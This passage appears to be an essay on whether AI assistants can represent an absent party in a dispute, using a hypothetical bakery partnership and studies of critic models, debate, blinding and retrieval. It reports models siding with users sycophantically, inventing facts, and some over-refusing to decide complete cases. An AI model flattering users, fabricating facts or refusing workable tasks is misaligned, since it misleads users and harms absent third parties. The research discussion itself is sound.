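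The court still rarely appoints amici. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. The court seems to have become more demanding since the reforms. In 2024, it modified 64 of the 308 proposed orders for electronic surveillance or physical searches, or 21 per cent, and rejected none outright. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court modified 82 of 257, or 32 per cent, and rejected three.

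These figures could reflect either closer scrutiny or weaker applications. A modification can be as minor as a shorter time limit or a new reporting requirement, so the increase doesn't show that the facts in the applications have become more accurate. Checking their accuracy would require comparing recent applications with the FBI's files, as Horowitz's office did.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continues under a one-year approval that the court gave in March, while Congress considers whether to restore the law. An opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, describes press reports that the court has criticised agencies for using filtering tools to search Americans' messages without recording the searches. That criticism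 would be a success for whoever prompted it, but the ruling is secret, so the public can't tell whether an amicus played a part.

### What each substitute can contribute

The table compares the three substitutes with the six things that Lee could contribute in person.

| Contribution | Candour from the other side's lawyer | Special advocate | Surveillance court's amicus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
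| New facts | Only those the lawyer knows | Only with the client's instructions | Technical information, but nothing from the target |
| Denial | Only if the lawyer knows of one | Can contest the evidence, but needs instructions to give another account | Only on issues the court identifies |
| Framing | No | Yes, by suggesting innocent interpretations | Partly, within the court's questions |
| Competing standard | No | Yes | Yes, and this is the main part of the job |
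| Unseen consequences | Only those the lawyer knows | Mostly those the client has mentioned | Yes for the public, rarely for the target |
| Authority to concede or settle | No | No | No |

The special advocate comes closest to a real opponent, mainly because the advocate takes one person's side and has met that person. An amicus may address the public consequences better than the absent person would. Someone under surveillance would want to end it in his own case and might not care how the ruling affected millions of others, much like the injured person suing Fuller's railway.

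A skilled stand-in can therefore attack the reasoning and the sufficiency of the evidence without help from the absent person. Suppose Lee had a special advocate who could read Dana's whole conversation with the assistant but couldn't contact Lee. The advocate would object to the word "took", point out that Dana had produced no bank statement, and suggest that the money might have been a repayment. The judge might well refuse to freeze the account on that basis. But only Lee could tell the advocate about the bookkeeper, and he wouldn't see why that mattered unless he knew what Dana was accusing him of.

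The European judges' training-camp example suggests that Dana should make her accusation against him specific. If she writes that he has been dishonest with the firm's money, he can do little more than deny it, like AE. If she instead writes that he withdrew $12,000 on Tuesday without her approval, he can reply that the bookkeeper told him Dana had approved it. The British government had secret sources to protect when it kept its allegations vague, but Dana has no such sources.

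## Can a critic model argue the missing side during a conversation?

Courts use special advocates in only a few serious cases. An AI developer could add a cheaper substitute, a runtime critic, to every conversation. The critic is a model, or a second pass by the same model, that objects to a draft answer during the conversation. Like a special advocate who couldn't contact Lee, it would read everything Dana had written and nothing from Lee. But it would work on Dana's actual dispute, which no test before release can do.

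### Four kinds of critic

In self-critique, the assistant drafts Dana's letter and is then asked, in the same conversation, to find faults in the draft and rewrite it. The model sees the draft along with everything it had before. This takes little extra computation but is unreliable, because models often miss mistakes in their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected an error in their own output with how often they corrected the same error when it seemed to come from someone else. On average, they corrected their own errors 64.5 per cent less often. Starting their next sentence with a word that signals a change of mind removed most of the gap, which shows that the models were capable of making the corrections. They were open models without extended reasoning, so current assistants may do better.

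*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes getting around the blind spot by giving the draft to a separate critic in a new conversation, where it looks like somebody else's work. The critic receives Dana's messages and the draft letter, and returns a list of objections. The assistant can then revise the letter, or the software can show Dana the objections. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested an elaborate version with four critical "parrots": one questions assumptions, one attacks the argument, one offers different interpretations, and one checks the logic. The original model replies to them and decides whether to continue, for up to three rounds.

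Developers can also assign sides to copies of a model. In the courtroom design that Steging and colleagues tested, one copy argues as the plaintiff, a second answers as the defendant, the plaintiff replies, and a third copy decides as the judge. In the bakery case, one copy would have to argue for Lee however convincing Dana's story was, but all three copies would read the same messages from Dana.

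The software rewrites the dispute so that nothing shows which person is the user, and sends it to a fresh copy of the model. This blinded copy returns a verdict without arguing for anyone, and the original model reads the verdict before it answers Dana.

Given Dana's request, a good critic model might produce the same objections as a special advocate, for instance that the $12,000 could have been a repayment. Its output might also include a question about whether the owners have any agreement about money, and a warning that locking Lee out could stop the staff's wages, since small firms often pay wages from their main account. A letter revised to address these points would be much fairer to Lee.

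But the critic could not accept terms on Lee's behalf or produce the bookkeeper's message.

### Why more thinking cannot reveal the bookkeeper's message

A theorem called the data-processing inequality explains this limit. It states that processing some data cannot add information about a question beyond what the data already contained. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to models that send each other messages. Let *Y* be the fact in question, here whether the bookkeeper told Lee that Dana had approved the payment. Let *C* be everything the critic has to work with, which is Dana's conversation and whatever the model learned in training. The critic computes its objection *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness. Then

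I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*),

where I(*Y*; *M*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *M*, a measure of how much learning *M* reduces uncertainty about *Y*.

The assistant already has *C*, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that *M* adds nothing to it. If the agents in a discussion have no evidence about the answer beyond what they all share, an ideal reasoner learns nothing more about the answer from their discussion, however long it lasts.

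Suppose 1,000 owners send Dana's message word for word, and in 200 of their firms a bookkeeper has told the partner that the payment was approved. In half of its runs, the critic's output includes the suggestion that somebody else may have approved the payment. Because the messages are identical, this suggestion appears for about 100 of the 200 firms and about 400 of the other 800. It is therefore true for about 100 of the 500 owners who read it, or one in five, which is the same proportion as among all 1,000.

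For the same reason, no number of critics can lower the minimum error rate for answers that commit to one side. A critic from another developer might have more information about partnership law or how often partners collect debts this way, which could improve the assistant's estimate for firms in general. But its training would include nothing about what the bookkeeper said to Lee.

The theorem is about an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that *C* allows. Real models fall well short of this. Two large numbers already determine their product, so a calculator adds no information in this sense, but most people still find it useful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise notes that a model with limited abilities can improve by spending more computation on what it already has. If the assistant had missed the connection between the lockout and the wages, a critic that pointed it out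 would be useful even though it had learned nothing new about the bakery.

Having models argue may not be the best use of the extra computation, though. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of models beat one model making a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts, usually with a vote on the answer. Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures may understate what groups of models can do. In a new experiment with a small open model, debate scored 56.7 per cent on exam questions and voting scored 58.1 per cent. The scores were statistically indistinguishable, but voting used less computation.

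People seem to face the same limit. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. It did not consistently improve accuracy, which fell slightly overall, although most people expected it to help. In the last experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy. Imagining the other side did help Brenner and colleagues' students, but those students needed no new facts.

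### Questions that bring in new facts

Asking Dana a question may be the most valuable thing a critic can do, because her answer adds information that was not in *C*. If the critic asks whether the business owed Lee money and she remembers the March email, the assistant learns something it could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

Current models can still improve at asking such questions. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers interviewing a client. For 461 Chinese and American court cases, legal experts separated what one party believed from what the court found. A simulated client answered the model's questions based on that party's beliefs. The model could ask up to ten questions before writing a legal memo, which a panel of other models compared with the court's findings. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84 per cent of the facts but asked only 58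 per cent of the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary. It scored 56 per cent for legal reasoning. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 per cent of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues. It had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Dana's assistant could make a similar mistake by recording every detail of the withdrawal but never checking whether it was a withdrawal of her money or a repayment of Lee's. A separate critic used only to work out how the other side would describe the payment might catch this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

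Models also did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk, or who relied on the lawyer to know what mattered, than with clients who argued with the lawyer. A critic may therefore be most useful to people who volunteer little, but they may also be the most likely to give up if the assistant asks too many questions.

The experts also made sure that a careful lawyer could discover or infer the truth about each disputed point from facts the client did not dispute. That rule is sensible for a fair test, but it excludes private facts like the bookkeeper's remark.

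### Hiding which side is the user's

A critic that reads the conversation without taking part in it may also be less inclined to side with the user. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models accounts of personal conflicts a piece at a time. The models favoured the narrator more when they replied along the way than when they only read the same material. A developer might therefore give the critic Dana's messages without the assistant's sympathetic replies.

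A blinded copy goes further by hiding who the user is. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans and inheritances. For each dispute, they wrote an account from each side based on the same facts. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, one labelled as the user's and the other as the other person's, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers swapped the labels and the order, then averaged over the order so that any change in the verdict had to come from the labels.

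Labelling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with it by an average of 9.3. A shift that large turns a 1 per cent chance into a 99 per cent chance, but it may not change the verdict when the model is already nearly certain. GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of the 60 disputes. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, favoured the user in all of them, with an average shift of 16.1.

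Telling the models to be fair did not solve the problem. Qwen still strongly favoured the user under every instruction. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which side was the user's, but it began to favour the other party when told not to be sycophantic. A model told not to be sycophantic could therefore leave Dana worse off than a neutral reader would, even if she were right.

To make the blinded version, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They then gave the copy's verdict to the original model, which usually followed it. This removed much of the bias, but GPT-4.1 still followed the copy more often when the verdict favoured the user (83 per cent of the time) than when it did not (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, though the same bias could also have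 affected how the models weighed the copy's verdict. A developer could avoid the problem by showing users the copy's verdict directly.

The researchers had to supply the copy's verdicts themselves. When the models were allowed to consult a copy, they rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. Software that creates the blinded version automatically would probably be more reliable.

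This is good evidence that blinding reduces favouritism when both people have given their accounts, but Dana's assistant has only hers. Blinding would change her message to something like "Person D reports that Person Q took $12,000 without asking". That would hide from the copy that Dana was the user, but it would not add Lee's account. ELEPHANT's third-person rewrites were closer to this situation, and they made little difference. Blinding would help Lee much more once he had told the assistant his side.

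### Advocates who read the same file

Steging and colleagues tested their courtroom on 1,250 yes-or-no questions about law and logic, using the small model GPT-5-mini. They compared the courtroom with a single ordinary answer, the parrots, and three copies of the model that revised their answers after reading each other's. The four methods' average scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

However, each method gave a different answer from the ordinary one on roughly 7.5 to 10 per cent of the questions. The table shows how often the method's answer was right in those cases.

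| Method | Model calls per question | Right when it disagreed with the ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies revising their answers | 9 | 51.9% |
| Courtroom | 4 | 47.0% |
| Parrots | about 3.5 | 42.6% |

Because every question had only two possible answers, the courtroom introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. But it was useful on some questions of interpretation, such as whether a privacy policy that covered "geolocation data" also covered location data from Wi-Fi. The ordinary answer was no, because the policy did not mention Wi-Fi. The plaintiff's advocate argued that the policy's definition included any information about a device's position, and the judge correctly agreed. An advocate for Lee could similarly argue that the March agreement counted as consent to the payment, if Dana had mentioned the agreement.

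Wrong "no" answers also made up a smaller share of the courtroom's mistakes. Steging and colleagues suggest that its more polarised structure may explain this. Another possible reason is that the plaintiff always argued for yes and spoke first and last. If Dana's advocate spoke last in every dispute, the design could bring back some of the favouritism it was meant to remove.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system that predicts which laws apply to Chinese legal cases. A prosecutor agent looks for facts that support liability, and a defence agent looks for exceptions and missing elements. Each agent must link every fact to a passage in the case description. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then tests whether the facts satisfy the requirements of each law.

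On one set of cases, LexGuard scored 79.0 out of 100 for how accurately it identified the specific laws that applied, compared with 75.5 for GPT-5.2, the model it was built on. Removing the two advocates lowered LexGuard's score to 69.6, and removing the solver lowered it to 61.0. The advocates therefore seem useful, but mainly as part of a system that checks what they propose. LexGuard was also somewhat harder to mislead with irrelevant legal claims, though they still misled it about half the time. Each case took nearly two minutes and cost about eight cents, which Dana might well accept for a letter that could end a partnership.

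LexGuard's defence agent reads the same description as the prosecutor. It can notice that nothing in the description shows intent, but it cannot report an alibi that the description leaves out.

Some of the best-known results for debating models come from experiments in which the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. Two models with access to the story argued for different answers and could show the judge verified quotations. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Lee's advocate would need his emails to be in the same position as these debaters.

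Debate can also help without a hidden text if the debaters know more than the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the results for model judges were mixed. Dana might similarly benefit from hearing two models debate partnership law, but she knows more than either of them about the facts of the bakery.

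Even giving each advocate different evidence might not be enough. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. Groups in which each model had only some of the facts answered correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single model with all the facts. If Lee had his own assistant and the two assistants discussed the dispute, Lee's might know about the bookkeeper but not mention it.

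### When the critic makes the same mistake

A critic is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. If Dana's assistant assumes that one owner always needs the other's consent to withdraw money, a second copy acting as the critic may assume this too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that models may base their answers on a user's mistaken legal premises, and both copies would get the same premise from Dana's message.

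Agreement between them could then make the answer look more reliable than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which eight of ten model judges prefer the same response, but three of the eight share a blind spot, so the eight votes should count for less than eight independent ones. Debate can make this worse. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the debating copies all settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the exam questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five copies that answered separately.

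Using a critic from another developer should help somewhat. But that critic may still argue badly for Lee if it believes Dana, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. A weak defence might then convince Dana that Lee has no better one.

The software should also not hide disagreements. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that keeping only the points agents agree on can never help an ideal judge, and makes the judge's decision worse when the disagreements contain useful information. If the critic objects that the payment may have been a repayment and the assistant disagrees, Dana should see the objection, because a revised letter alone could leave her unaware that the two models disagreed.

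### Putting words in Lee's mouth

An advocate for Lee needs facts to argue from, and Dana's conversation contains few that help him. The model may make some up, such as that Lee texted Dana before the payment or that she had approved several like it. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) found that every model it tested had particular trouble recognising when a question lacked necessary context, and notes that models often invent what is missing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' interviews, a client gave evasive answers about an online report and a photograph. Kimi-K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable, although the client had established neither.

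Those inventions helped the client. An advocate for the absent party could also invent facts in that party's favour, and Dana might abandon a sound claim because of a text message that never existed. An invented defence could also hurt Lee. If the critic wrote that he had needed the money for rent, Dana might take this as his likely excuse and become more certain that he had stolen it. She might also feel that she had already considered his side and see less reason to call him.

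The critic could guess correctly and write that the bookkeeper had approved the payment. But it would write this just as often about bakeries where no such conversation took place, so Dana would have no reason to believe it. It would be much more useful for the critic to ask whether anyone else could have approved the payment, because Dana might then think to ask the bookkeeper.

A developer could reduce the risk by borrowing LexGuard's rule that every fact must have a supporting passage. If the critic stated something about Lee that Dana had not mentioned, the software would delete it or turn it into a question. A red team could test this rule before release, because testers can compare the critic's statements with the conversation without knowing what happened at the bakery. But the rule would not catch errors in Dana's own account. The claim that Lee took the money "without asking" would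 pass because Dana wrote it.

The critic should therefore also separate what Dana has documented from what she has only stated, and tell her what evidence could settle the open questions. This would include the bank statement, the owners' emails about the loan and any written partnership agreement. Dana could probably find most of these before sending the letter and share them with the assistant, which would otherwise have only her account.

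## Can retrieved arguments, precedents or records supply the other side?

Dana would not have to find every document herself. Many assistants can use retrieval, which means searching the web, a company's files or a user's email and adding the documents found to the model's input before it answers. A critic can only rework Dana's messages and what the model learned in training, but a retrieved document may contain new information.

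One common method uses a separate model to convert the query and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software scores each document by multiplying each number in its list by the corresponding number in the query's list and adding up the results. It then gives the assistant the few documents with the highest scores. Older methods, still widely used, score documents by the words they share with the query.

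The assistant could retrieve general arguments for partners in Lee's position, earlier cases and rules about such withdrawals, or records of this dispute, such as the owners' emails and the firm's ledger. It receives all of these as text, and a polished article on partnership law may look more authoritative than a line in the ledger, even though the article's writer knew nothing about the bakery.

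### A search in Dana's words

The assistant has to write its query from what Dana has told it. A search for "partner stole money" will mostly find pages about embezzlement, frozen accounts and calling the police. A search for "partner repaid a loan" will find pages about what owners may take back after lending to their own firms. Lee would much prefer the second search, but Dana has not mentioned a loan.

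People's own searches have the same problem. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People who thought caffeine was healthy were somewhat more likely to search for its benefits, and people who thought it harmful were more likely to search for its risks. Of the students told to look up the benefits, 52 per cent then chose a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36 per cent of those told to look up the risks. In a study where people picked their own food or drink to research, only 8 per cent said they had chosen search terms to confirm what they believed. Dana could easily start a one-sided search without meaning to.

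Asking participants to consider the opposite search beforehand roughly halved the gap between the two groups' beliefs. Letting people run a second search of their own did not help. Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the search engine to return results from both sides, and users rated these broader results just as useful and relevant. This suggests developers should fix the search, since warning Dana about her search terms would probably do less.

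An assistant that writes its own queries may avoid the problem, depending on the model. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a small search engine and questions about fictional people and events. When the user first suggested a wrong answer, two versions of GPT-5.6 became 55.5 and 41 percentage points less likely to find any evidence against it, and their accuracy fell by 43.5 and 42 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

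MiniMax M2.5 found the evidence almost as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 21.5 points. Telling models to look for evidence against the leading answer helped several of them, but MiniMax opened more of that evidence and became less accurate. The experiment's search engine matched keywords, so a model that repeated the user's words would find documents containing them. A better search engine might remove some of the effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) similarly found that models answered fewer health questions correctly when the user's question assumed something false, even when they had helpful documents.

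### Arguments for people in Lee's position

A developer may want every search to return arguments from both sides, but the search may miss one. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) tested search methods on BERDS, a set of about 3,000 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. Most of the questions had two opposing answers. Even the best method found every perspective in its top five results for only about 40 per cent of the questions.

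The missing arguments were usually available. Chen and Choi pooled the top hundred results from several retrieval methods on a large collection of web pages, and the pool covered every perspective for 89 per cent of the questions. When they entered one side's claim as the query, each method's results shifted towards that side. They called this "retriever sycophancy", although matching the query to similar texts is enough to produce the shift.

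More recent search models still have trouble with questions that have several answers. Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MULTI3IR*, took questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and listed about five perspectives for each. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one perspective concerns the chemistry of pigments and another how people react to blue food. The top ten results from three current search models included support for 35 to 40 per cent of the perspectives. When the researchers searched for each perspective separately, the figure rose to between 70 and 72 per cent, so the collection did contain many of the documents that the original questions had missed.

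Song and colleagues then trained small adjustments that turn one query into five different ones, which raised coverage to between 56 and 59 per cent. On BERDS, the three models' top ten results included between 65 and 89 per cent of the perspectives without the adjustments, and between 85 and 90 per cent with them. These figures are not directly comparable with Chen and Choi's 40 per cent, because Song and colleagues counted each perspective separately, while Chen and Choi credited a question only if all its perspectives appeared in the top five.

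A developer can get some of this benefit just by running more searches. *WARP* (2026), which deals with sellers' opinions, adds separate queries for good experiences, complaints and neutral facts, and so finds documents that a single search ranks low. *DIVERGE* (2026) writes queries to fit a chosen viewpoint. When it rewrites an answer from that viewpoint, it instructs the model not to add factual claims. The same instruction would be sensible for any software that argues on Lee's behalf.

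From searches like these, the assistant would very likely learn that partners often lend money to their firms and that a withdrawal can be a repayment. It could then suggest a different framing to Dana, and perhaps a different legal standard. But the results would be the same for every owner who sent Dana's message, so the assistant could not learn from them what the bookkeeper had told Lee.

### Cases that somebody else chose

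Earlier cases could give the assistant more specific guidance than general arguments. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed collecting example questions along with people's judgements of how an AI system should respond to them. It started with 33 legal questions, many from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy.

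Twenty legal experts then discussed which details would change the response they considered appropriate. For the game company, these included whether children played the games, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 wrote new versions of the question that varied each detail. In one version the advertisers collected nothing, in another they collected data independently, and in a third they shared it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate possible responses to each version, including a refusal, a detailed answer and a follow-up question.

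In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way of using such cases. Their method finds past cases whose descriptions resemble the new one, has a person or a model decide which of them are true precedents, and derives the decision from those. They tried to match the judgements of five groups of people on moderating Reddit comments and rating how toxic posts were. For four of the groups, the method matched significantly better than written rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people applied it and 21 to 33 points when language models did.

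The method assumes that a case's description contains all its relevant facts. This is reasonable for a Reddit comment, because the comment is what moderators have to judge. Dana's message, however, describes a withdrawal and leaves out the loan. The closest matches will probably be other messages about partners who took money, while the cases that would help Lee are about people collecting debts. The assistant therefore faces Sunstein's problem of deciding which similarities matter before it has seen the right cases.

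Whoever chooses the dimensions decides which differences the repository can represent. Feng and colleagues gave this job mainly to legal experts, though members of the public could adjust the cases afterwards. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), members of a community discuss cases and base their rules on the cases they agree about. Students in two university classes used it to set rules for using AI in their coursework. *Botender* (2025) generates cases automatically to reveal disagreements about how a community's chatbot should behave. These methods let more of the people subject to the rules take part, but they do not include Lee.

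Lawyers would probably think to vary whether the firm owed the partner money, but they might not think of a bookkeeper who passes on one owner's approval to the other. That omission is harder to notice when the questions come from an advice forum, because posters usually tell only their own side. Adding cases from accused partners would help, as it would in red-teaming.

Some developers may prefer to use cases in training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that training models to reason from cases made them less harmful and less likely to refuse innocent requests. Whether the cases come from training or a search, their dimensions could help the assistant find good questions to ask Dana, such as whether the firm owed Lee money.

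### The right rules and missing facts

An assistant given the correct rule may still not notice that it lacks a fact the rule requires. Afane, Robitschek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this on claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. The state's labour department gave them access to its training materials for the officials who decide claims. The researchers wrote 250 questions and left critical facts out of 56 per cent of them, so that the correct answer to those was "inconclusive".

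Four AI systems received the relevant statutes and official guidance through retrieval, but on the cases with missing facts they answered correctly only 15 per cent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 68 per cent of these cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the worker.

The instructions were part of the problem, because they included the phrase "provide clear determination" and did not mention that a case might be impossible to decide. Afane and colleagues then gave three of the systems fuller instructions, including an order to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row is SPEC, the researchers' own procedure.

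| System | Complete cases | Cases with missing facts | Complete cases, fuller instructions | Missing facts, fuller instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | – | – |

The fuller instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at noticing gaps, but it also started refusing to decide cases that had no gaps. An assistant like this would keep asking Dana for more information after she had supplied everything it needed.

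SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists, separates the search for gaps from the decision. After retrieving the relevant guidance, one copy of the model lists everything the law requires without judging the case. A second copy compares each item with the stated facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews this work and decides which gaps could affect the outcome. If *R* is the set of requirements and *F* the set of stated facts, the procedure looks for

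G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}.

If any gap in *G* is critical, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists what it needs. Otherwise, it decides the claim.

SPEC answered 89 per cent of questions correctly. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had detected missing facts only 8 per cent of the time on its own, so the improvement came from the procedure, not a stronger model. The independent review was especially important. When the researchers merged it with the second step, accuracy on cases with missing facts fell to 70 per cent.

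This is some of the best evidence that software can detect when it lacks facts it needs. The skill may matter even more outside the test, as Afane and colleagues cite a study in which officials sought more facts in 87 per cent of real claims. But real gaps are messier than those in the test, where researchers took a complete story and removed facts they already knew mattered.

### Who knows why the pay fell?

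One of their examples involves a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut. The employer had reduced the hourly rate from $35 to $25, called the reduction permanent and blamed budget constraints. Similar jobs in the area paid between $32 and $38. The 29 per cent cut left the worker's rate $7 below the bottom of the local range, so the claim looks strong enough to approve immediately.

Under Colorado's guidance, the reduction must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. To decide whether it was unreasonable, the official has to consider economic conditions, the employer's finances, whether the employer singled out this worker, and whether workers in a similar position accepted the cut. The example gives little or no information about most of this. The table shows who might be able to supply the missing information.

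| Missing fact | Who would know | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether others doing the same job had their pay cut | The employer | Payroll |
| Whether those workers accepted the cut | The employer and the workers | Signed notices, resignations |
| How serious the budget problem was | The employer | Company accounts |
| Economic conditions | Anyone | Public statistics |
| Whether this worker objected | The worker and probably the employer | Emails, or their memories of a conversation |

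A web search could probably supply the economic conditions. The employer has most of the other facts, and the worker may not know them. Suppose the employer's records show that all 12 people in the job took the same cut, that 11 of them stayed, and that the firm was nearly bankrupt. The cut looks far more reasonable than if the employer had reduced only one person's pay. The checklist can't uncover these facts, but the official can use it to decide what to ask the employer.

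Dana's assistant could use a similar checklist, but the list of requirements might have gaps because partnership disputes rarely come with an official guide as detailed as Colorado's. SPEC also treats a stated fact as established unless another stated fact contradicts it. That works fairly well for benefit claims, where the employer can contradict the worker and the procedure flags the conflict. In Dana's conversation, nobody would contradict "without asking", so the checklist would mark it as satisfied. A developer could fix this by having the checklist record who stated each fact and whether the other side has had a chance to answer.

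### Records from the bakery

The bakery's emails, contracts and ledger could settle some of these questions because they record what happened there, unlike an article or an earlier case. The March email would confirm the loan. If the bookkeeper entered the $12,000 in the ledger as "loan repayment, approved by Dana", the assistant could find Lee's private fact in a document that Dana already has the right to open.

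In the earlier example, the owners of 1,000 firms send identical messages, and at 200 of those firms the bookkeeper told the partner about an approval. Suppose 120 of those 200 have such an entry in their ledgers, and no other firm does. If the assistant searches all 1,000 ledgers, it finds the 120. Among the remaining 880 firms, 80 have a partner who heard about an approval, so an empty search lowers the chance that the partner heard about one from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. Only records of the actual dispute can change the chance in this way, because only they differ between firms whose owners sent the same message.

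An empty search is informative only if the assistant looked in the right place. A text from the bookkeeper to Lee would be on Lee's phone, not in Dana's mailbox, so finding nothing in her mailbox would leave the chance at 20 per cent. If they spoke in the shop, there may be no record, and only Lee or the bookkeeper could report the conversation.

As a co-owner of the firm, Dana might be able to open Lee's work email. It could contain the bookkeeper's message, but also Lee's letters to a lawyer or a doctor, which the law may forbid her to read. If she connected his mailbox to the assistant, she would also be sharing his messages with an AI company without his agreement. The assistant should not search it simply because she has the password. The firm's ledger may also list staff wages, so the assistant should look only at entries about the loan and the withdrawal.

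Dana also decides what to upload. She could include the bank statement showing the withdrawal and leave out the March email, much as the partisan law students passed on only the facts that helped their clients. If the omission is innocent, she can fix it by letting the assistant search her whole mailbox, although a search for "Lee took money without asking" could still miss an email about monthly instalments because they share hardly any words. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) found that rewriting queries reduced search models' bias towards exact word matches by 39 per cent on average. The assistant should also search for loans, repayments and any other agreement between the owners, whatever words Dana used.

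If Dana is hiding the email, a better search won't help, because she can delete it or refuse access. The assistant can still tell her which records it asked for and did not receive, and decline to describe the money as stolen until it has seen them. It should also be careful with screenshots, which are easy to alter.

### What the March email leaves out

A genuine record can mislead when the person it concerns cannot explain it. Suppose the assistant finds the March email, which sets the instalments at $8,000. Lee withdrew $12,000, so the assistant might reasonably tell Dana that he took $4,000 too much. This is better than calling the whole withdrawal theft, but it also gives Dana a more precise accusation.

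Lee might explain that the previous instalment was $4,000 short because the firm had to repair an oven, and that he was collecting the difference. The bank records would show the smaller payment but not the reason. Someone who had heard only from Dana might take the smaller payment as evidence that the owners had agreed to reduce the instalments, which would make the $12,000 look even worse.

Afane and colleagues describe how officials who decide benefit claims use submissions from both the worker and the employer, and also interview people and request documents. They can show the employer a payslip and ask what it means. Dana's assistant can't do this with the March email unless Lee joins the conversation, but Dana can send him a copy and ask how he arrived at $12,000.

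## Do challenge and appeal features let the other party in?

If Dana sends Lee the March email and asks about the $12,000, he can answer because she chose to ask. He may also want his own way to dispute what the assistant told her. Developers and lawmakers have created many challenge features, which are controls or procedures for disputing a system's output. They range from a thumbs-down button to a formal appeal, and most of those in chat assistants are open only to the user.

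### What Dana can do

Dana can ask the assistant for a new answer, ask it for the case against her, report an answer to the developer, or argue.

A new answer comes from the same model with the same information. Suppose the assistant sides with Dana in 30 per cent of its replies to her message. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of five sides with her is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent, and she can stop when she gets the one she wants. Klem and Peters repeated their tests and found that real chatbots are often more consistent than this. The button is therefore most likely to change the verdict in borderline cases, where Dana has least reason to trust the answer she prefers.

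Dana can ask for the case against her, which has the same value and limits as a runtime critic, except that she has to think of asking.

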